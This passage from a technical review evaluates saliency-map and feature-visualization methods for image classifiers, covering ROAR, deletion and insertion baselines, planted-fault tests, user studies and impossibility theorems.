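| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (on the gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (on the gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

The three basic methods mostly did worse than random removal. Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed, but lost this advantage as more were removed. Adding ordinary SmoothGrad to the gradient and Integrated Gradients made both even worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than all the other methods. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each of the 15 noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

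Squaring the scores, without averaging, was enough to make the basic methods perform slightly better than random removal. Ranking pixels by signed scores leaves the strongly negative ones in the image, where a retrained network can use them. Dropping the signs therefore helps here, although it had made Integrated Gradients look worse than it was in the randomization tests.

It is less clear what a drop in accuracy proves, because ROAR measures how much information about the label is removed with the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and they acknowledge that redundant information can hide a good ranking. For example, if a network calls a husky a wolf because of the snow, a faithful map marks the snow. If an experimenter deletes the snow from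 every photograph and retrains, the new network can learn to use the animal instead. Its accuracy may hardly fall, and the faithful map then gets a bad score.

The shape of the erased area also affects the retrained network's accuracy. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) erased half of each photograph in a collection of 200 bird species, without using a network to choose the pixels. The retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy when the erased pixels were scattered, but only 28.2% when they formed one random rectangle of the same area. Neighboring pixels are usually similar, so a network can still use what remains between scattered holes, but a rectangle may cover the bird's whole head.

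They then smoothed the maps of real saliency methods. Smoothing uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the network. But it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another. It also improved most scores on ROAD, a later variant of ROAR meant to reduce such side effects. Among the unsmoothed maps, the patchiness of the mask accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in retrained accuracy.

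The same paper gives an extreme example with two pixels, where the label equals the first pixel and the second is irrelevant. A saliency method ranks the first pixel top for some networks and the second for others, so its maps carry information about the network. If a program then rewrites every map to rank the first pixel top, the ROAR score becomes perfect, even though the maps are now identical and carry no information about any network.

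Grad-CAM's maps are already coarse, so smoothing them helped little, and this coarseness may be why Grad-CAM does well on such tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR experiment on small photographs in which Grad-CAM was among the best methods. When Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation chose the pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone. The paper's new method matched Grad-CAM after its maps were smoothed.

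Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of the methods' large lead could come from the shape of the regions they remove.

### What to put in a pixel's place

ROAR takes a lot of computation, and Hooker and colleagues had to generate 540 altered datasets to run it. Most researchers use a less demanding test called deletion, which keeps the original network, replaces the top-ranked pixels step by step and records how fast the class score falls. Insertion does the reverse, adding the top-ranked pixels to an empty or blurred image. For both tests, researchers must decide what a "removed" pixel looks like.

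Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran the deletion test on ResNet-50 with more than 15 saliency methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, changing only what replaced the deleted pixels. They tried black, the average color, noise, shuffled pixels and several others. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favor a particular method.

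They studied the problem in a model simple enough for a proof, a weighted sum of pixels. Blacking out a pixel changes this sum by the pixel's weight times its value, so methods that estimate this product, such as gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, give the best possible ranking. Adding random noise to a pixel changes the sum by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are best. Suppose one pixel has weight 1 and value 4, and another has weight 3 and value 1. Blacking out the first lowers the sum by 4 and blacking out the second lowers it by 3, so the first matters more. Adding the same noise to each changes the sum three times as much for the second, so by this test the second matters more. Both rankings are correct because they measure the effects of different changes to the input.

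Insertion gave much steadier rankings, but that is because about 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the picture is still mostly filler and unlike any real photograph. The replacements that removed the most information also produced the strangest pictures, and with most of them ResNet-50 confidently classified an image made entirely of filler. Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement for each network, an image that brings the activations of the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This improves the trade-off but doesn't remove it.

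These scores are still the usual measure. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, even train a second network to produce maps with the best possible insertion score. As is common, they use black pixels as the baseline for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Their maps also pass the randomization test, but because the method was trained on insertion, a high insertion score is weak evidence that the maps would help with anything else.

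### Networks with a planted fault

Researchers who deliberately plant a fault in a model know what its saliency map should show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. Given the backgrounds alone, the network still classified sky as "bird" and bamboo forest as "dog" 97% of the time. It had learned to rely on the background, so a good map should highlight the background.

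They compared the maps of 15 methods with a mask that covered the whole background and none of the animal. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they had clearly outperformed the others in ROAR. Squaring probably concentrates the scores in a few pixels, which leaves most of the background blank. With a more lenient mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, all methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. VarGrad moved from the bottom two to first place, although both masks are reasonable choices.

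Saliency maps also didn't help detect mislabeled training data, another common fault. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels, the maps for the mislabeled photographs looked much like those from a network trained with the correct labels, with similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.99.

An engineer who inspects a network seldom knows what fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) recreated this situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category. They classed a network as faulty if adding the artifact to other images made it switch to that category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

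The table shows how closely the maps for images with a tag matched a mask that marked only the tag. A useful method would score high for the networks that rely on the tag and low for those that ignore it.

| | Hands: relies on tag | Hands: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
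| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlight the tag whether or not the network uses it. For dogs, the plain gradient even gives a higher score to the network that does not use the tag. Guided Backpropagation is best at finding the tag but also produces the most false positives, as expected of a method that largely reproduces the image. None of the four reliably revealed the blurred background.

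Without tagged images to inspect, the engineer has to detect the fault from the maps of ordinary ones. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that this is not possible, because maps from faulty and normal networks were too similar. Their numbers are not entirely convincing. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, which is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb.

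Their study with 200 people is better evidence. The participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without any explanation, the median rating of the faulty network was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned the participants about possible artifacts. The maps seem to have made people a little more doubtful without leading them to reject the network. The median fell to 2 only in the group that received the warning and used TCAV. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines with example images, so it can find a tag only if someone thinks to test for tags.

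The maps may contain information that people can't see. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a second network. For each artifact, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on simple computer-drawn shapes, and used heatmaps from 70 of each to train the judge. For the remaining 60 networks, the judge identified the faulty ones from a single heatmap 80% of the time when the artifact was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, against 50% for guessing. On images of the affected category *without* the artifact, it was right 84 to 90% of the time. This goes against the strongest reading of the 2022 result, but the judge was trained on labeled maps from 140 networks with and without that fault, which an engineer with one suspicious network would not have.

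In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues planted triggers, small patches that make a network give a chosen wrong answer. They measured the average pixel-by-pixel difference between a mask of the trigger and the map from each of 16 methods. Most methods' maps were usually closer to the mask than an edge detector's, but all except occlusion's were nearly always further from it than a blank map. Occlusion is the 2013 method in which Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across the image.

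A saliency map can score worse than a blank map and still make the trigger easy to find. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the image. A blank map is wrong by 1 on that 5% and right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.05. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a value of 0.06 everywhere else has an average error of 0.057. Beating the blank map also shows little, because a map that marked one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would do it.

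### Outlines of objects and lesions

Localization tests compare a map with the outline of the object. In 2016, a method called class activation mapping, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, showed that a network trained only on image labels could locate objects fairly well, and later papers reported improvements. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found that these papers had tuned their methods using location labels, which the methods were meant to do without. When they tuned every method on the same small set of images with known object locations, the five most recent methods showed no major improvement over class activation mapping. Training directly on that small set gave better results than any of the methods.

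*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of abnormality. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located abnormalities significantly less well than a separate group of radiologists did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities with complicated shapes and on small ones, which its coarse grid, enlarged to the size of an X-ray, can hardly trace.

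If a saliency map overlaps poorly with the lesion's outline, the map may be wrong about the network, or it may be right and the network may use something other than the lesion. Good overlap is ambiguous too, because the map may highlight the lesion only because it stands out in the image. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* therefore includes maps from an untrained network and two edge detectors as baselines. If these highlight the lesions as often as the trained network's maps do, training does not explain the overlap.

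### Maps in the hands of users

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and saliency maps, and rated whether each classifier was ready for sale. For a sound classifier, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 out of 5 with gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps, respectively. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3, but some participants still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected classifiers with mislabeled training data or a randomized top layer, but they explained that the predicted breeds were wrong, and the maps had little influence on their decisions.

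In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and three other kinds of visual explanation on nearly a thousand people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for four candidate answers and on average picked the correct answer only 40% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the explanations did carry some information.

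Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked people to decide whether to accept a network's answer. Saliency maps helped no more than showing a few similar photographs from the training data. When the task was identifying dog breeds, people who saw the maps did worse than the network alone. The automatic scores that researchers use to rank saliency methods correlated poorly with how well people did, so a good score on deletion or localization is weak evidence that a method will help people.

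In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons compared five explanations of an anatomy-recognition system. They gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score, 3.62, and a map of the system's certainty the highest, 4.18. These scores don't measure whether the explanations helped the surgeons.

### Two shortcuts that maps helped to find

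Saliency maps have uncovered real faults that nobody planted. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined a classifier that recognized horses in a standard photograph collection. Its heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, often lit up a corner of the picture instead of the horse. In that corner was a tag naming the photographs' source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs. (The classifier was of an older type and not a convolutional network.)

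The heatmap alone would not have established that the classifier relied on the tag, because the bright corner might have been an error of the method. The researchers checked the training data and found that the tag appeared with horses. When they erased the tag, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labeled the photograph "horse". To avoid looking through thousands of heatmaps, they also wrote a program that groups those with similar patterns, so a person had to look at only a few examples from each group. Photographs with a tag formed their own groups.

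In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*). The networks were nearly perfect on X-rays from the sources they had trained on but much worse on X-rays from other hospitals, which revealed a problem before anyone made a saliency map. The maps then suggested the cause, since they highlighted lettering and other features near the image borders as well as the lungs. Positive and negative X-rays had mostly come from different places, and these details indicated the source. To confirm this, the researchers edited the markings and checked how the output changed. They also trained image-generating networks to turn positive X-rays into negative ones and back, which exposed systematic differences between the two sets.

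These successes fit the experiments with planted faults. The tag and the lettering were visible, compact and present in the images that the researchers inspected, as the planted tags had been when maps found them. In both cases, a person had to recognize that the highlighted feature was medically or zoologically irrelevant, and researchers had to rule out a false alarm by experimenting on the network. Saliency maps were useful for raising suspicions, but they probably would not have raised any about a fault like a blurred background.

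### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Wang and colleagues point out that a saliency map has as many unknowns as the image has pixels, but only one output score to explain. Countless maps would fit that score. Designers narrow the choice by requiring certain properties, and two of the most popular are completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever one network's output is a weighted sum of two others', that network's map is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both have these properties. SHAP averages a pixel's effect over many combinations of present and absent pixels.

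Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that a complete and linear method is not necessarily useful. Their result applies to model classes flexible enough to include functions that rise and fall near the image in question, which covers most neural networks. In this setting, nobody can use the map to answer some simple questions about the network's behavior more reliably than by tossing a coin, such as whether the score would rise if a certain pixel became slightly brighter.

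A one-pixel image shows why. The pixel's baseline value is 0 and its actual value is 1. In network A, the score always equals the pixel's value. In network B, it does so up to 0.9, then rises steeply to 1.1 and is falling again when it passes 1 at the pixel's actual value. Both scores go from 0 to 1 between baseline and image, so completeness requires both maps to give the pixel an attribution of 1. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's. The same happens with Integrated Gradients on larger images whenever the network's score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel. Completeness solved the saturation problem by accounting for the whole path from the baseline, but as a result the map no longer shows how the score responds to small changes in the image itself.

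The theorem shows that a method can be complete and linear and still produce misleading maps. It doesn't show that such maps always mislead, or how often they do, and trained networks may behave more like A than like B. It also doesn't apply to methods that lack either property. The plain gradient, which is not complete, directly measures the effect of making the pixel slightly brighter, but it fails to show other effects, such as what happens if the pixel goes black. Bilodeau and colleagues advise first deciding what one wants to know, then testing the network on it directly by changing the input and recording the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this when they pasted the tag onto a car.

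A change to an image too small for anyone to notice can also greatly alter the saliency map, even when the network's answer stays the same. A single map is therefore weak evidence, even about a single photograph.

### Against random and centered maps

More recent comparisons include maps that ignore the network, such as random noise or a blob in the middle of the image. A blob can do surprisingly well because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Skliarov and others in which several saliency methods beat a random map on ordinary photographs of objects. Kuturin and colleagues built a detector for a harder task, identifying AI-generated photographs in online product reviews, where the evidence may be a faint texture spread over the whole picture.

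Their detector uses a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. For 200 real photographs with an AI-edited region and 60 wholly generated images, they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and compared the drop in the detector's score with the drop for a random map. A positive number means the score dropped more for the map than for the random one.

| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs |
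|---|---|---|
| RISE (many random masks) | +0.177 | +0.106 |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| Blob in the center (control) | +0.037 | −0.058 |
| Edge detector (control) | +0.015 | −0.037 |

The values in the first five rows are reliably above zero for both edited and generated photographs. (Attention rollout traces how a transformer passes information between parts of the image.) Of the 15 saliency methods in the experiment, 12 beat the random map on edited photographs and 8 on generated ones. No version of Grad-CAM beat it on either kind, although Grad-CAM had been the best method on chest X-rays. This may be partly because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks and does not carry over easily to other kinds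 of network.

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had done worse than random removal in ROAR, but the two results are compatible because Kuturin and colleagues did not retrain. Hooker and colleagues had also found that the basic methods seem to work without retraining. The blob is as compact as a region can be and did not beat the random map, which is some evidence that the shape of the blurred region was not decisive here.

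The results still depend heavily on the setup. An earlier version of the detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no method beat the random map on that version. In the same version, replacing regions with the average color instead of a blur reversed the result for one whole family of methods, as Picard and colleagues' work would suggest. The researchers did not repeat this check on the final detector, and blurring may favor occlusion, which uses the same operation to make its maps.

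The edge detector did best at placing a map's brightest point inside the edited region, succeeding 65% of the time, compared with 60.5% for occlusion and 56% for the central blob. On a measure of overlap with the edited region, the best saliency method and the blob scored almost the same (0.466 and 0.462), but the result depended on the size of the edit. The saliency method scored higher on the 58 photographs with small edits (0.336 to 0.290), while the blob scored higher on the 8 with the largest edits (0.925 to 0.743).

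## Feature visualization and its tests

Unlike a saliency map, which concerns a single photograph, feature visualization is meant to show what a unit detects in general. A program synthesizes an image that strongly activates the unit. If the image shows what the unit detects, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit responds to photographs. From 2020 on, researchers tested whether people can make these predictions.

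### From noise to a picture

The procedure, activation maximization, relies on the same kind of gradient as a saliency map. In training, a program holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Here it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts with random static, *x*, and runs the network to get the unit's activation, *a*(*x*). A backward pass gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. The program moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and begins again:

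$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The number η sets the size of each step. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) take 1,000 steps in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. The climb usually ends at a local peak, an image that no small change can improve, although a very different image might activate the unit more. The method also requires an input that can change by tiny amounts, such as pixel values rather than words.

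To visualize a channel, researchers can adjust the image to raise either the activation at one position of the channel's map or the average over the whole map. *Feature Visualization* mostly used the average. Each additional copy of a pattern raises the average, which is probably why so many of these images show one pattern repeated. To visualize a class, researchers usually raise its score rather than its probability.

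In this basic form, the procedure fills the image with fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but mean nothing to a person. Pooling and filters that move several pixels at a time seem to be part of the cause. Some pixels then contribute to more filter positions than their neighbors do, so the gradient has a checkerboard pattern, which gradient ascent adds to the image.

To get a legible picture, researchers add constraints. The simplest are a penalty on differences between neighboring pixels and a slight blur after each step. Both suppress real edges along with the static.

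Another method is jitter, in which the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image by a small random amount before each step. A fine pattern that depends on its exact alignment with the filters loses its effect when it moves by a pixel, while an eye keeps its effect.

A third constraint changes what the program adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from gradual changes of brightness across the whole picture to very fine stripes. The program can store the image as a list *z* of wave strengths and adjust those instead of the pixels, on a scale that lets broad waves grow quickly and fine ones slowly, roughly as in photographs. With jitter included, the step becomes

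$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\,a\bigl(\tau(F^{-1}(z))\bigr)$$

where $F^{-1}$ turns the waves into pixels and τ is a new random shift, rotation or change of scale at each step. Zhu and Cangelosi applied this to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For the class "ladybug", all four gave red and black spots. They judged the results by eye and knew the class names, which makes it easy to find a ladybug in a pattern of spots.

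The strongest constraint is a learned prior. Researchers train a second network, a generator, to turn lists of numbers into realistic photographs. Activation maximization then adjusts the list, so every image it can produce looks more or less like a photograph.

### Whose picture it is

None of these constraints comes from the unit. With a penalty *R* for roughness, the program no longer looks for the image with the highest activation but for the one with the highest value of

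$$a(x)-\lambda R(x)$$

Suppose an image's score is its activation minus λ times its roughness. One image has an activation of 10 and a roughness of 6, and another has an activation of 8 and a roughness of 1. If λ is 0, the first image scores higher, 10 to 8. If λ is 1, the second scores higher, 7 to 4. The choice of λ therefore determines which image the reader sees for the same unit.

Adjusting waves instead of pixels leaves all the peaks where they were, but it changes which direction is steepest, and therefore which peak the program reaches from a given start.

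*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a scale from unconstrained optimization, which produces static, to searching a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most, which involves no synthesis. Images get more realistic toward the dataset end, but the risk of misleading correlations also grows. For example, a generator trained on photographs may well add a whole dog to a patch of brown fur because it has never produced fur without a dog. The article acknowledges that with a learned prior, such as this generator, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

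Researchers accepted the difficulties of feature visualization because of the claim that optimization separates the causes of a unit's activation from their correlates. In photographs, fur nearly always appears with eyes and ears, so the photographs that most activate a fur unit will contain many eyes. A synthesized image should contain an eye only if the eye itself raises the activation.

One of the article's examples shows how a single synthesized image can mislead. For one unit of GoogLeNet, the plain procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. A second procedure synthesized several images at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. It compared which channels were active together in each image and penalized similar results. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs from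 the dataset broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. However, the article warns that rewarding differences can also introduce unrelated details, and it gives eyes as the example.

Visualizations of another unit showed cats, foxes and cars. The researchers thought such cases suggested that single units may not be the right things to visualize, and they wrote that feature visualization alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". They also acknowledged that a dataset of photographs has the advantage of including images that activate a unit slightly or moderately, whereas optimization generally produces one extreme example.

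### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested the claim with a prediction task. Participants saw two photographs, one from those that activate a certain channel of GoogLeNet most and one from those that activate it least, and had to say which was which. To help them, most trials also showed nine reference images with very high activation and nine with very low activation. These references were either synthetic images made with the method of *Feature Visualization* or photographs. In trials without references, participants performed close to chance.

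Ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, which were meant as a simple baseline. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident. A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references.

| References | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
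| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One high, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

The last row matters most in practice because publications often print a single synthetic image per unit. With one such image, people were wrong more than a third of the time on the easiest pairs the researchers could find.

Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference, and neither did the choice of units. Participants did only slightly better on units hand-picked for their legible images than on random ones, which weakens the common suspicion that published examples owe their appeal to careful selection. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and some found them exhausting. Borowski and colleagues could not say how participants had found the right answer, and were often surprised that they had.

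An obvious objection is that the test used photographs, which gave photographs an advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want explanations of how networks handle natural images, and that synthetic images were supposed to be more precise because they don't depend on the dataset. The reply is fair for prediction, but the task can't settle the claim about causes. If the top photographs for a unit that responds to fur all show dogs on lawns, the strongly activating photograph in the test probably does too, and a participant who believes the unit responds to grass will answer correctly.

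Testing whether people understand what causes a unit to respond requires changing the photograph. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and others asked people to predict the effect of covering part of an image, which can remove one feature, such as fur, and leave another, such as a lawn. This test should have been the most favorable one for synthetic images, because the main argument for them had been that they show causes better. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) quotes the study as finding "no evidence" that feature visualization gives people a better causal understanding of a unit than simple alternatives do. That doesn't prove the methods equal, but it weakens the main argument for synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues also cite ratings by Gale and others as evidence that people often struggle to make sense of the images.

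### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

All of these results concern GoogLeNet, a 2014 network. A larger network might be easier to interpret because it has more units, so each unit may not have to serve as many purposes. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the networks had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those answers passed the quality checks.

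With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. For the seven networks tested with both kinds of reference, photographs always helped more than synthetic images. With synthetic images, people tended to score lower on the more accurate networks.

That last trend may reflect the method used to generate the images more than the networks themselves. Researchers had tuned the method on GoogLeNet for years. Zimmermann and colleagues automatically adjusted two important settings for each network but could not revisit all the others. The finding that scale does not help is better supported for photographs, which don't have to be generated.

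One network stood out because its synthetic images were much more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. It had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image, which should leave fewer meaningless patterns for the optimization to exploit. Photographs for the same units were still far more helpful than its synthetic images.

The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues made a small change to the task for two networks. They replaced the most extreme photographs in each pair with photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. These still activate the unit very strongly, since only about 13,000 images in a collection of 1.3 million activate it more. With synthetic references, accuracy fell close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. With photographs as references, it also fell sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

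This harder task would be unfair if the most extreme photographs formed a separate group with a different subject. The researchers found no such group, since the number of photographs tapers off smoothly toward high activations. People who did well on a unit with extreme photographs also did not reliably do well on it with milder ones. The 82% result from the first experiment is therefore good evidence about the extreme end of a unit's range but very little evidence about the rest. In announcing *Feature Visualization*, Google Research had promised to show what every neuron detects, and a picture does not show that if it hardly helps anyone recognize the top 1% of cases.

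### How the images travel through the network

Geirhos and colleagues used no human judges and instead compared the activations that synthetic images and photographs produce inside the network. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units on its way to the "cat" score as photographs of cats do. They tested this for class units of GoogLeNet because nobody disputes what a class unit is supposed to respond to.

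They chose 10 of the 1,000 classes at random and made 10 synthetic images for each, with the method of *Feature Visualization*. They recorded the activations of every layer for these images and for photographs that the network classified correctly. To compare two images at a given layer, they ranked the layer's activations for each and computed the correlation between the rankings. That gave three averages per layer: $r_{\text{same}}$ for two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ for a synthetic image and a photograph of its class. The result is the position of the third between the other two:

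$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}}-r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that a synthetic cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another photograph of a cat would, and 0 means that it resembles one no more closely than a photograph of an airplane would.

The similarity measure was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third, in the layers near the unit the image was made to activate. Two other similarity measures showed the same pattern.

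Some difference in the early layers is harmless, because those layers respond to edges and colors, and a synthetic image doesn't need to match the colors of a photograph. But the difference extends well into the layers that, according to *Feature Visualization*, respond to patterns and parts of objects. It matters there because a useful picture of a cat should show the parts of a cat.

To check whether the synthetic images fail merely because they look odd, Geirhos and colleagues used photographs from a newer version of ImageNet, on which networks make more mistakes, and from a collection containing only objects that ImageNet does not have. In all but the last few layers, two of these photographs from the same class still resembled each other more than a synthetic image resembled its own class. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result. Synthetic images may be much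 stranger than any photograph, but that would be a weak defense of them.

A weakness that is harder to dismiss is that the correlation compares activations position by position. Photographs of cats tend to have the cat in the middle, whereas a synthetic image may have eyes and ears all over it. Such an image could activate the right channels in the wrong places and so have a low correlation. Comparing whole channels, regardless of position, would show how much of the gap comes from this mismatch.

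Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". They have a good case for the class units of this network, visualized with this method. An image that reaches a high "cat" score by an unusual route through the network is still evidence of what can activate the unit, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network classifies a photograph of a cat. The experiment also did not test hidden units, which are the subject of most published visualizations.

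A high value also doesn't prove that an image shows what the unit detects. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all cows stand on grass. A realistic synthetic picture of cows on grass would get a high value, and the reader would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

### Two units with the same extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behavior on photographs stays almost the same. Such tampering is rare, but it raises the question of what a visualization can guarantee about a network that no one has altered, which they address with a theorem.

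Suppose that activation maximization works perfectly. For a unit *f*, it delivers the image with the highest activation, the image with the lowest, and both values, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. A user wants to predict the activation for any new image. One strategy needs no pictures at all: always guess the value halfway between the two. The error can then never exceed half the range. According to the theorem, no way of reading the pictures has a better guarantee. Whatever rule *g* the user applies to predict activations from the extremes, and whatever the unit, there is another unit *f′* with exactly the same extremes for which

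$$\max_x\,\bigl|f'(x)-g(x)\bigr|\;\ge\;\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

A single gray pixel is enough to see why. Let *x* be its brightness, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and take two units:

$$A(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad B(x)=\min(1,\,2x)$$

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Units A and B both have their lowest activation for black and their highest for white, so a user can get the same pair of pictures for each. At medium gray, A is at its minimum and B is at its maximum, so any single prediction is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A second theorem uses the same two units to show that the user can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the unit's range.

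Unit B reaches its maximum over a whole range of brightness, and a user who noticed this could tell the two apart. That escape is not always available. Take an image of two pixels, *p* and *q*, and two units that are plain weighted sums:

$$C=0.99\,p+0.01\,(1-q),\qquad D=0.01\,p+0.99\,(1-q)$$

C and D each have exactly one best image, with *p* white and *q* black, and exactly one worst image, with *p* black and *q* white. If both pixels are white, C is at 0.99 and D is at 0.01. The best image shows whether each pixel should be white or black, but not how much each pixel matters.

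The theorems hold for neural networks in general, including those that fit their training data as well as possible, and for units whose activation only rises with brightness. A guarantee is possible under very strong assumptions, such as the unit being a straight-line function of a single number.

The theorem is compatible with the results of Borowski and colleagues, whose participants were right 82% of the time, because it concerns the worst case. Any given way of interpreting a unit's extremes would fail for some unit with the same extremes, but the theorem doesn't establish how often training produces such a unit. People also bring a great deal of knowledge to the task. A person who sees a synthetic image full of stripes will guess that the unit responds moderately to faint stripes and hardly at all to teapots, and for most trained units that guess may be about right.

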